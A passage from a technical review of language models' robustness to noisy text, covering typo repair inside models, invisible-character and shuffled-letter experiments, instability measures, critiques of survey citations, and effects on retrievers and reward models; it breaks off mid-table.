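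The model's answer also depends on this step. Llama2-7B named the capitals of 95% of countries when the country's name was intact and 88% when it was split into two pieces. With split names, deleting random updates lowered accuracy from 88% to 74%, while deleting the updates that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%. This is strong evidence that the step matters for split words. The evidence for misspelled words is less direct, because the deletion tests used only correct spelling.

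### Letters and context

A scrambled word leaves two kinds of evidence, its own letters and the words around it. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, varied the two separately. They scrambled a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the interior letters of long words, so that "relationship" might become "relatinioshp", and they replaced between none and all of the surrounding words with blanks. At each layer they measured

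similarity = (*x* · *y*) / (|*x*| |*y*|),

where *x* is the state of the original word and *y* is the state of the last piece of the scrambled word. A score of 1 means that the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

In three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the similarity started near zero and rose through the layers. It ended close to 1 when a quarter of the interior letters were scrambled and at about 0.5 when all of them were. Blanking out the context made almost no difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words. Wei and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on the letters, whereas people turn to context when they can't recognize a word from its letters.

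That conclusion is probably too strong, for two reasons. All the words had at least ten letters, and few other words are spelled like a word that long. The models also process text from left to right, so a token's state can't reflect the text after it. In "Which medal is liquid at room temperature?", the clue that "medal" should be "metal" comes after the word. A later token can combine the word with the clue, but a measurement taken at the damaged word won't show this.

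Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, explain why so many English words can be identified from their letters regardless of order. They counted how many of the roughly 1.1 million distinct word forms in the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts, become indistinguishable from another word when letter order is ignored. Only 1,372 (0.12%) do if the first and last letters stay in place, such as "form" and "from", and 13,904 (1.27%) do if every letter can move.

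Those percentages understate the problem for running text because the 13,904 words include very common ones, such as "who" and "how". The 13,904 words occur 2,567 times each on average, or about 36 million times in total, in a corpus of about 100 million words. The 1,372 words occur only about 2.5 million times in total.

A model can tell most of these words apart from context. Sperduti and Moreo hid the ambiguous word in each sentence and had BERT choose among the candidates. BERT chose correctly 96.6% of the time when the first and last letters were fixed, and 97.0% when they were not. Always choosing the more common word would also do well on a pair like "from" and "form", so context doesn't account for all of this accuracy. The rest of each sentence was also clean, whereas in a fully scrambled text the surrounding words would be scrambled too.

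It is less clear which parts of a network repair typos. Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons (individual values inside the feed-forward networks) that were more active for misspelled words than for clean words or words split in unusual places. The most responsive 0.5% were mainly in the early and middle layers of Gemma 2 models, and in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Based on earlier research into what layers do, the researchers suggest that the early and late layers repair typos using nearby tokens, while the middle layers use wider context.

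Switching those neurons off shows that they matter for clean text as well as for typos. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on definitions with one typo fell from 86% to 73%, and accuracy on clean definitions fell further, from 100% to 84%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons changed little. The method also doesn't separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted.

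The evidence for specialised attention heads is weaker. Heads are the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. Wei and colleagues found certain heads that consistently linked the pieces of a scrambled word, but did not test the effect of switching them off. When Tsuji and colleagues switched off the heads that responded most to typos in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 95% to 67%, but switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 33%. A large model seems to repair typos with many of the same components it uses for ordinary text.

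### Typos, shuffled letters and invisible characters

Zhuo and colleagues tested how far this repair can go by damaging GSM8K questions in three ways: making several typos in a word, shuffling its letters, and inserting invisible characters. The table gives Qwen3-30B's percentage accuracy without extended reasoning, calculated by adding up the correct answers in their breakdown.

| Share of words damaged | Typos | Shuffled letters |
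|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| 30% | 48.2 | 71.3 |
| 50% | 29.5 | 60.5 |
| 70% | 12.2 | 48.4 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 38.5 |

The model still solved more than a third of the problems when every word was shuffled, but almost none when every word had typos. It lost less than 3 points when every word was spelled correctly but split into single-character tokens, so the splitting of words into smaller tokens can't explain either decline.

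The gap probably arises because shuffling keeps every letter, while this typo method destroys some. It makes four edits in each damaged word, far more than a careless typist would. Its substitutions include neighbouring keys and lookalike symbols, so four replacements can turn "fiber" into "d1v3r", which looks more like "diver". Shuffling "fiber" might produce "brfie", whose letters fit very few English words, chiefly "fiber" and "brief", and the model can usually tell which was meant from the rest of the question. This explanation is an inference from how the two methods work. An experiment could test it by varying how many letters the typos destroy while keeping the number of damaged words the same.

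Zhuo and colleagues proposed inserting Unicode control characters into text, partly to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. These characters are invisible on the screen, but a tokenizer still has to process them. They leave the original text intact but can outnumber its characters. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, by the number of control characters inserted after each ordinary character.

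| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek, without | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, without | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, without | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

The models scored almost the same on clean text, but between 2% and 71% when each letter came with three invisible characters. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a model tolerates this noise. Reasoning helped in nearly every case with the invisible characters, but ordinary typos lowered GPT-5.4's score more when it reasoned at length. Reasoning may help more when the noise is obvious and follows a pattern.

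The pattern of inserted characters seems to matter, as well as their number. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B scored 43.4% when exactly one invisible character followed each letter, but 25.8% when the number varied randomly between zero and two, which also averages one if each number is equally likely.

### Silent recovery and explicit rewriting

A model can clean up a question in its internal states, or it can write out a clean version and work from that. Zhuo and colleagues sorted answers by whether the model first restated the question correctly, restated it with mistakes, or went straight to the solution. In one faulty restatement, a robe that takes bolts of blue fibre became a robot that takes blue balls.

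Qwen3-30B was much more likely to solve a damaged question when it restated the question correctly. When 30% of the words had shuffled letters, it restated 86% of the questions correctly and solved 81% of those. It restated 14% with mistakes and solved only 11% of those. Writing the question out may not be the reason for the difference, since a lightly damaged question is easier both to restate and to solve.

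Changing the prompt provides better evidence of how a model recovers meaning. When one invisible character followed each letter, telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise before solving the problem raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding one worked example raised it to 78.8%. The instruction raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy only from 10.0% to 16.2%, but an example raised it to 50.8%. With two invisible characters per letter, Llama's accuracy was only 3.3% even with the example.

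Part of the gain may come from the information in the prompt, which included a statement that the text contained invisible, meaningless characters and an example of removing them. A better test would compare this prompt with one that describes the noise but omits the request for a restatement.

Some of the sorting also looks wrong. When every word contained typos, 16% of Qwen3-30B's answers were labeled as restating the question correctly, but only 3% of those answers were right. A model that solves 94% of clean problems should solve most of the problems it has restated correctly. Qwen3-30B did the sorting itself and probably accepted restatements that had changed the problem. Sorting errors would affect the measured link between restating a problem and solving it, but not the accuracy figures.

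Explicit rewriting can't fully explain how a model recovers meaning, because the model has to identify a damaged word before it can write the word correctly. Llama-3.1-70B also solved 9% of the problems with one invisible character per letter without restating them first. This is weak but fairly direct evidence that a model can recover words without rewriting them, although such answers may still mention the quantities from the question in their working.

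Zhuo and colleagues considered two ways silent recovery could work. The model might follow a rule, such as skipping every second character, or it might gradually build up a meaning from noisy evidence. They favour the second explanation. The model restated the questions in normal tokens, whereas a model that skipped the noise and copied the rest might be expected to produce single characters. Accuracy also fell when they put an irrelevant story, damaged in the same way, before the problem, although a fixed rule should work equally well on a long text.

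In a comparison using a single GSM8K problem, the model's internal states for the clean question and its noisy version drifted apart as the text went on. Some attention heads still focused on the ordinary characters and ignored the invisible ones, so the model may filter out part of the noise even if it doesn't follow a strict rule.

### Six kinds of noise in small models

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how noise affects a model's output with how it affects the model internally. They used 300 Wikipedia passages and six small models: four sizes of GPT-2 (2019), and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise by replacing characters at random, imitating keyboard typos, replacing tokens or words at random, substituting synonyms, or shuffling the tokens within a stretch of text.

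They measured the change in output as the edit distance between the continuations of the clean and noisy passages, divided by the length of the longer one. They also measured how poorly the model predicted a text of *T* tokens:

prediction loss = −(1/*T*) × sum over *t* of log *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it).

For the smallest GPT-2 model, the loss on clean text was 3.9.

| Noise | Output change at 5% | Output change at 30% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% |
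|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Shuffled order | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

At 30% noise, random characters changed the output most, but random tokens raised the loss most. Random tokens and random words changed the output by almost the same amount, although their losses differed by more than a point.

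Character noise looks especially harmful here partly because altering 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words. The loss is also hard to interpret because it appears to include predictions of the altered text. No model can predict a token drawn at random, so the loss would rise somewhat even if the model recovered the original passage perfectly.

To compare internal states, Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment. They put the states from the clean run into a table *A* and those from the noisy run into a table *B*, with one row per token, subtracted each column's average, and calculated

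similarity = ‖*A*ᵀ*B*‖² / (‖*A*ᵀ*A*‖ ‖*B*ᵀ*B*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both runs. In the smallest GPT-2, random characters and keyboard typos gave the lowest scores, while shuffled order left the states fairly similar. But typos change the number of tokens, so the tenth row of one table may belong to a different word from the tenth row of the other. Some of the apparent disruption is therefore just misalignment.

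They also estimated how many dimensions the states vary in, using each state's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Heavy character noise lowered this number in the early layers, and random tokens raised it more than any other noise did. Different kinds of noise therefore affect the states differently, but these estimates don't show which kinds the model recovers from.

They measured how widely each attention head in the smallest GPT-2 spread its attention over earlier tokens. At 30% noise, attention tended to spread out more in induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The correlation ranged from 0.27 for random characters to 0.61 for shuffled order.

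In a more direct test, they ran the model on noisy text but replaced one head's output with its output from the clean run. This helped most with heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to. Across the heads, the correlation between how much a head copies and how much of the prediction loss its replacement recovered was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled order. It remained positive after they allowed for each head's layer and the size of its weights. This doesn't show that copying itself repairs the text, because the heads that copy most might be influential for some other reason.

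### Random and optimised edits at the same positions

An adversary can choose both where to change a text and what to change it to, and comparisons with random noise often don't separate these two advantages. Chan and colleagues separated them by picking token positions at random. For each position, they used the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss responds to small changes in the input, to list the 50 replacements expected to raise the loss most. They tried all 50 and kept the one that raised it most. In the control, they put random tokens in the same positions.

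Optimised tokens did more harm than random ones in all six models, at both 5% and 30%. With 5% of tokens replaced, the loss of the smallest GPT-2 rose from 3.9 to 4.8 with random tokens and to 5.4 with optimised ones, about 1.6 times the increase. At 30%, the loss reached 8.5 with random tokens and 11.0 with optimised ones. The continuations also changed more with optimised tokens, by 0.25 compared with 0.18 at 5%, and by 0.64 compared with 0.57 at 30%. Internal states were also examined in the smallest GPT-2 at 30%, and optimised tokens disturbed them more than random ones did.

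The positions and the number of edits were the same, so the difference must come from the choice of replacement. An adversary that could also choose the positions would probably do more harm. However, the replacements could be any token in the vocabulary and did not have to preserve the meaning, so the 1.6 figure doesn't apply to typos.

Small models are useful for this kind of work because researchers can inspect every state and repeat a run with little compute. Researchers can use them to show that an effect exists, such as the extra harm from optimised tokens at fixed positions, and to expose problems with a measure before applying it to a larger model. But small models are a poor guide to how much noise a large model tolerates. Encoding text as one token per character lowered the smallest Qwen3 model's GSM8K score by 35 points, but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by less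 than 3. Internal processing may also differ. In the test by Wei and colleagues, the states of heavily scrambled words kept moving towards the original word in the two smaller Llama models, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they moved away again in the later layers.

The task matters as much as model size. The six models had to continue a noisy passage rather than answer a question about it, and Zheng and colleagues found that base models can recognise damaged words and still continue in garbled English. A large change in GPT-2's output may therefore mean that it imitated the noise rather than misunderstood the text.

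## What the surveys conclude and what their sources measured

A survey can combine many experiments into a general conclusion about robustness to noise. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how the survey defines robustness and what the experiments measured.

### What counts as robustness

In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) define robustness very broadly. They call a model robust if it keeps its performance, reliability and intended behaviour, including accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness, when its inputs, its context or the underlying data vary. These variations include natural noise, rewordings, missing information and deliberate attacks. More formally, they define robustness as the degree to which a model's output "remains stable or correct" when a perturbation changes the input, or when the input comes from a different kind of data than the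 model learned from.

A model can give stable answers that are wrong, and its flip rate can be high even when its accuracy drop is small. Under this definition, studies of accuracy and studies of consistency can both support the same claim, even though they might rank the same models differently.

Kumar and Mishra list seven dimensions of robustness, and they separate resilience to adversarial attacks from the handling of noisy input, such as typos, grammatical errors, and scanning or speech-recognition errors. But the benchmarks they describe that misspell words, such as AdvGLUE, PromptBench and R2ATA (Gan and colleagues' set of misspelled reasoning problems), all use misspellings designed to make a model fail. The safety survey by Chen and colleagues likewise presents its examples of altered text as attacks. Readers who take results on deliberately chosen typos as evidence about ordinary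 ones will underestimate how robust the models are.

One benchmark in the survey, SCORE, varies the wording of the prompt, the random seed and the order of the answer options. These changes are not attacks, and they don't damage the text. For each question, SCORE computes the share of all pairs of answers that agree, then averages these shares over the questions to get a consistency rate. If nine of ten prompts lead to answer B and one leads to C, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, so the rate for that question is 80% whether or not B is correct.

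The survey also counts two different things as noisy input: errors in the text given to a model and flaws in the data used to train or fine-tune it. Kumar and Mishra say flaws in that data can make a model more brittle. Flawed training examples may well do that, but typos in the training text could have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, suggested that models cope with realistic typos because they have seen so many of them.

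### Three statements and their sources

Kumar and Mishra write that models handle naturally occurring noise poorly, including misspellings and errors from scanning and speech recognition. They cite "Singh et al., 2024", which appears to be *Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* by Singh, Singh and Vatsal (2024). But according to that paper's abstract, generative models are fairly robust to common perturbations, "contrary to popular beliefs".

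The survey's statement is closer to the paper's review of earlier work, which lists studies that found noise harmful, including *Noisy Text Data: Achilles' Heel of BERT* (2020). Singh and colleagues point out that these studies didn't test recent generative models. If the survey's statement comes from this review, the evidence behind it concerns an older generation of models.

Kumar and Mishra also cite Gan and colleagues on testing whether generated code stays correct when the instruction contains typos. But Gan and colleagues tested reasoning problems, not programming, as the survey's own description of R2ATA shows. The survey mentions only the typos that Gan and colleagues chose, and omits the random typos they used as a comparison, which did much less harm.

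A third statement isn't based on an experiment. Kumar and Mishra write that most failures of models in production, according to their analysis, stem from overlooked robustness factors rather than accuracy alone. They don't say how many such failures there were or how they classified them.

The general warning may still be right. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found substantial losses from random typos in mathematics. But the survey gives no figure for how much accuracy a model loses to random typos.

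### Comparing vectors instead of answers

Singh and colleagues based their conclusion about noise mainly on embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent texts. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of a clean text and its corrupted version, much as Wei and colleagues did for single words. If the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, the researchers considered the model robust. They didn't test whether noise changed the answers to questions.

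The texts were essays by learners and native speakers of English (BEA-19), sentences by learners (JFLEG) and film reviews (IMDB). A program applied one to five kinds of noise in succession, including scanning errors, keyboard slips, split words and deleted words. The table gives the average similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Text and number of perturbations | GPT embedding model | BERT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
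| BEA-19, one | 98 | 98 | 50 |
| BEA-19, five | 91 | 91 | 32 |
| IMDB, one | 98 | 99 | 83 |
| IMDB, five | 94 | 95 | 70 |
| JFLEG, one | 92 | 93 | 11 |
| JFLEG, five | 79 | 80 | 6 |

BERT matched or beat the GPT embedding model in all 15 combinations of text and number of perturbations. Llama, the only one of the three that generates text, did far worse than both. The test therefore does not support the idea that generative models tolerate noise better than BERT. It also provides no direct evidence about GPT-4, because the model labelled "GPT" was text-embedding-ada-002, a separate OpenAI model that produces vectors rather than text.

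A similarity of 98 is hard to interpret without knowing the similarity the same model gives for two unrelated texts. Suppose each text's vector is the sum of a part that all texts share and a part of its own, with all parts at right angles. If the shared part makes up 90% of each vector's squared length, two unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.90, and 0.91 for a lightly corrupted text would be a poor result. With no shared part, unrelated texts have a similarity of 0, and 0.91 is high. Singh and colleagues didn't report the similarity of unrelated texts, so the scores of the three models may not be on the same scale.

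The noise was also lighter than "five perturbations" suggests. Singh and colleagues discarded any corrupted text whose Jaccard similarity to the original was below 0.7. This is the number of distinct words that both texts contain, divided by the number that appear in either. If *k* of a text's *n* distinct words turn into misspellings, the requirement becomes

(*n* − *k*) / (*n* + *k*) ≥ 0.7,

which holds only if *k*/*n* is at most 3/17, or about 18%. For noise that only misspells words, the test therefore covers texts in which more than four fifths of the distinct words were intact.

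Some of the perturbations should have changed the vectors. One replaces words with their antonyms, which could turn a positive film review into a negative one. If a model produces nearly the same vector for both reviews, the vectors don't reflect the change in meaning, but the test counts this as robustness. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations sometimes change the meaning.

Llama's low similarity scores don't show that it failed to understand the text. Its similarity on JFLEG was at most 11, yet when asked to correct JFLEG sentences, it scored 51.9 on GLEU, which measures overlap with human corrections. GPT-4 scored 64.9. Even an unchanged sentence gets some credit under GLEU, so not all of Llama's score reflects successful corrections. Joining up to ten sentences into one text raised Llama's similarity by 54%, so the similarity measure seems to depend on text length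 as well as noise.

The correction task is better evidence of tolerance than the vectors. Three annotators compared GPT-4's corrections with human ones for 100 texts from each collection, and preferred GPT-4's 73% of the time for JFLEG and 68% for BEA-19. GPT-4 can evidently correct real writers' mistakes when asked, but, as with the scrambled sentences, this doesn't show how well it answers questions that contain such mistakes.

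### Why similar vectors can lead to different answers

Tests of BERT had already shown that similarity can stay high when accuracy falls sharply. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, one wrong letter lowered BERT's accuracy at sorting questions by more than 11 points, while in tests by Singh and colleagues its similarity after one perturbation was 93 or more. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different texts and Moradi and Samwald had trained BERT for the task.

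Romanou and colleagues used an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to compare clean questions with perturbed ones, and found an average similarity of 0.962 across all their perturbations except paraphrases. Typos still lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a related model of the same size, from 78.5% to 70.0% on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

Geometry explains how this can happen. For two vectors of length 1,

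distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity).

A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of 0.20, or a fifth of the vector's length, and 0.962 to a distance of about 0.28. Whether a move changes the answer depends on its direction and on how close the vector was to the boundary between two answers, and the similarity score measures neither. The score can support the claim that a perturbed text is still recognisable to the embedding model, which is roughly how Romanou and colleagues used it, but not the claim that a model's answers are safe from noise.

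### Stable averages and unstable answers

Measuring accuracy avoids this problem, but average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) studied this in *The Illusion of Robustness* by placing 10,000 tokens of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long, before benchmark questions. The questions themselves were left intact, so lost information could not explain any change in the answers.

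They sampled 20 answers to each question without the extra text, and 20 with it (two for each of ten random texts). For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the extra text minus the share without it. The average of Δᵢ over all questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also reported two other measures:

instability = average of |Δᵢ|

worst-tail degradation = average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

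Instability is related to the flip rate, but it counts partial changes. If a model goes from 20 correct answers out of 20 on a question to 10 out of 20, the question counts as 0.5 rather than as a whole flip.

Both measures would be above zero even if the extra text had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of 20 answers to it will differ in accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance component by repeatedly drawing simulated experiments from the answers given without extra text, and subtracted it. The table gives the corrected results for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The first four models ran without reasoning, and Gemini used its lowest reasoning setting.

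| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Drop in worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example. Its average accuracy didn't change, but its instability was 4.3 points, so gains and losses must each have averaged a little over 2 points across all the questions. Accuracy on the worst tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points, which accounts for about 2 points of the average loss. Nearly all the loss was therefore on a tenth of the questions, and gains on other questions offset it.

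Noise affected different questions in each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a developer can't find the vulnerable questions by testing a different model. Questions on which a model was already uncertain tended to change more, but the correlation was only 0.21 once the researchers measured uncertainty and change from separate samples. Uncertainty barely predicted whether an answer would get better or worse.

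Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to produce some instability, and so were ordinary web pages and earlier, unrelated questions. Longer texts generally did more harm than short texts and affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08.

Reasoning reduced instability considerably. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points, and the drop in its worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning also helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but raising it from medium to high did not improve the worst tenth. The table therefore probably overstates the instability of models used with reasoning switched on.

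Typos probably also flip answers while barely changing the average, since Tran's word swaps did, but these effect sizes don't carry over to typos because typos damage the question itself.

### Task difficulty and prompt sensitivity

Romanou and colleagues separate difficult questions from unstable ones by splitting the variance of a model's results. They give each question in many versions and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If *p* is the share of versions of a question that the model answers correctly, then

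total variance = variance of *p* across questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term reflects task difficulty, since it is large when a model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second term reflects prompt sensitivity and is zero if the prompt version never matters. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total.

Suppose a model always answers six of ten questions correctly, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 70% and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The two unstable questions have a variance of 0.25 each and the other eight have none, so the average over the ten questions is 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 24%.

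For most of the open models, prompt sensitivity accounted for about half of the variance. For the commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, it accounted for more than about 25%. This share, the brittleness score, can rise as a model improves, and a score of one half doesn't mean that half the answers change. For example, a model that always gets nine questions right and gets a tenth right half the time has an accuracy of 95% but a brittleness score of 53%. The score is this high because the model gets no question consistently wrong, which would add to the rest of the variance.

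The score also covers much more than typos, including personas, emotional appeals, paraphrases, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a prompt once, so some of the measured sensitivity may be ordinary variation between runs. They therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of the perturbations.

The accuracy figures are easier to use. The next table gives averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percent.

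| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| Typos | 74.4 | 64.7 |
| Common words deleted | 74.1 | 65.6 |
| Runs of spaces inserted | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| Words split | 76.7 | 70.4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 78.5 | 70.3 |
| Free paraphrase | 78.7 | 69.4 |

Claude lost 4.3 points to typos, a fairly small loss given that each word had a 50% chance of being selected for them. It lost 6.5 points when the program inserted runs of up to ten spaces at random places, although this removes no letters. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typos, but it also lost 4.6 to a free paraphrase with no spelling errors, so some of its loss on typos may come from a general sensitivity to wording.

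A second analysis of Claude, covering typos, deleted words and runs of spaces, gives smaller losses. It left out questions for which a program couldn't extract an answer. Claude's accuracy fell by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%, compared with an average of about 5 points for the same three changes in the main results. Answers the program couldn't read may explain part of the difference, as they did in the experiment with Haiku, though the second analysis probably also gave more weight to the larger benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.4 points. It helped GPT-4.1 much more with irrelevant text, perhaps because a model can more easily ignore extra words by reasoning than restore damaged ones.

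The form of the answer matters even more in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, word-level changes to the prompt lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the damage into their code. When the prompt contained split words, for instance, a model might write "numbe r" where the program needed "number". The logic was often sound, but the code wouldn't run. On the word problems of GSM8K, the same group of changes lowered Llama's score by only 3.2 points, so the HumanEval result alone would exaggerate Llama's sensitivity to noise.

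Noise can also change which model looks best. A single perturbation altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Typos changed the order less than quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt did. Much of this instability therefore comes from formatting rather than damaged text.

### Requiring every answer to be right

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard to newer models, including GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants with, for example, different names, reordered clauses or a changed image. The variants are deliberate edits rather than random noise, and they may change the correct answer.

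The strictest score counts a family as solved only if the model answers each of its four questions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The table gives the results for the five best models, in percent.

| Model | One try | Same question, four tries | Whole family, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
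| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Average | 96.9 | 95.5 | 85.8 |

Most of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from counting four questions as one, not from unstable answers. A model that gets 96.9% of questions right, never changes its answer to a given question, and makes its errors at random places in the benchmark would solve all four questions in a family 0.969⁴, or 88%, of the time. Asking the best models the same question four times lowered their scores by only 1.4 points on average.

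Requiring a correct answer on every repeated try lowered scores more for weaker models. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, scored 74.8% on one try but answered correctly four times in a row only 60.9% of the time. Controlling for variation between runs therefore matters most with weaker models.

Two features of the benchmark make the models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary text. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. More than half of the questions come with an image, and visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure.

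Kelly and colleagues recorded which questions models get wrong and found that different models often failed on the same one. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Some questions are harder than others, so these shared failures don't contradict the finding by Zhang and colleagues that irrelevant text affects different questions in each model. That study measured which answers change when the question stays the same, which seems to depend on the particular model.

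### The strongest claim the evidence supports

The evidence supports a general claim about average accuracy on English questions with multiple-choice or short answers. With typos in roughly 10% to 50% of the words, the recent frontier models in these studies kept between about 84% and 95% of their clean accuracy. The highest figure is for Claude Opus 4.5, and the lowest is for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and neighbouring-key typos. The range doesn't cover code, where a model can copy the typos into its answer, or other languages, where losses can be larger. It also comes from only a few models, none released in the second half of 2026.

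Most individual answers stay the same under light noise, but some change even when the average doesn't, and no measure in these studies reliably predicts which ones.

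## When a language model is turned into a retriever, a grader or a robot controller

Engineers often build retrievers, reward models (which score other models' text) and robot controllers from language models. They usually train the language model further and replace its written output with a vector, a score or a movement. The resulting system may not keep the original model's tolerance of typos.

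### Why tolerance can be lost

A chatbot can write out a corrected version of a damaged question before answering it, which helped Qwen3-30B handle invisible characters. A retriever or reward model typically cannot do this, because it processes the text once and produces only a vector or a number. Its layers may still rebuild a misspelled word internally, but any damage they don't repair affects the output directly.

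Search results are also sensitive to small shifts in a vector. A retriever can score a passage by the dot product of the query's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*. Passage 1 then ranks above passage 2 as long as

*q* · (*d*₁ − *d*₂) > 0.

Suppose all the vectors have length 1 and the passages score 0.82 and 0.80, a lead of 0.02. If a typo shifts the query by δ, the lead changes by δ · (*d*₁ − *d*₂), which can be as large as |δ| × |*d*₁ − *d*₂|. If the noisy query has a similarity of 0.98 to the clean one, |δ| is 0.20. If the two passages have a similarity of 0.90 to each other, |*d*₁ − *d*₂| is about 0.45. The lead can then change by up to 0.09, more than four times the original 0.02.

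A shift in a random direction would rarely reorder these passages. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for such vectors, it would typically change the lead by only about 0.0014. But the shift from a typo isn't random, since turning "metal" into "medal" probably moves the query towards passages about medals. The right passage also has to outrank many others. MS MARCO, a standard test collection, has 8.8 million passages and about one relevant passage per query.

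Further training can change what a model ignores, too. Engineers often train a reward model on pairs of responses to a prompt *x*, where people preferred response *y*₁ to response *y*₂. They adjust the model's score *r* to maximise the average of

log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. Nothing in this formula requires a misspelled response to get the same score as a clean one. If longer responses usually won in the training data, the model may learn to reward length instead. For some graders, sensitivity to typos is even desirable, since a teacher marking essays may want to take off points for spelling.

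### Fine-tuned chatbots from 2023

Further training may weaken a model's tolerance of noise. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that robustness, measured with a test called TREvaL, tended to fall as models went through supervised fine-tuning, which trains them on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answers people prefer. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, but the experiments in its earlier version (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used Llama and Llama 2 models from 2023, which are now several generations old.

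The researchers chose 1,000 questions that called for long answers. They misspelled words, swapped words or substituted synonyms, changing 10%, 20% or 33% of each sentence. A reward model then scored how helpful the answers were, and the drop was

(score for clean question − score for noisy question) / score for clean question.

The table gives the drop in percent. The average covers all three kinds of change at all three levels.

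| Model | Training | Average | Misspelling, 10% | Misspelling, 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | base model | 7.8 | 10.2 | 30.5 |
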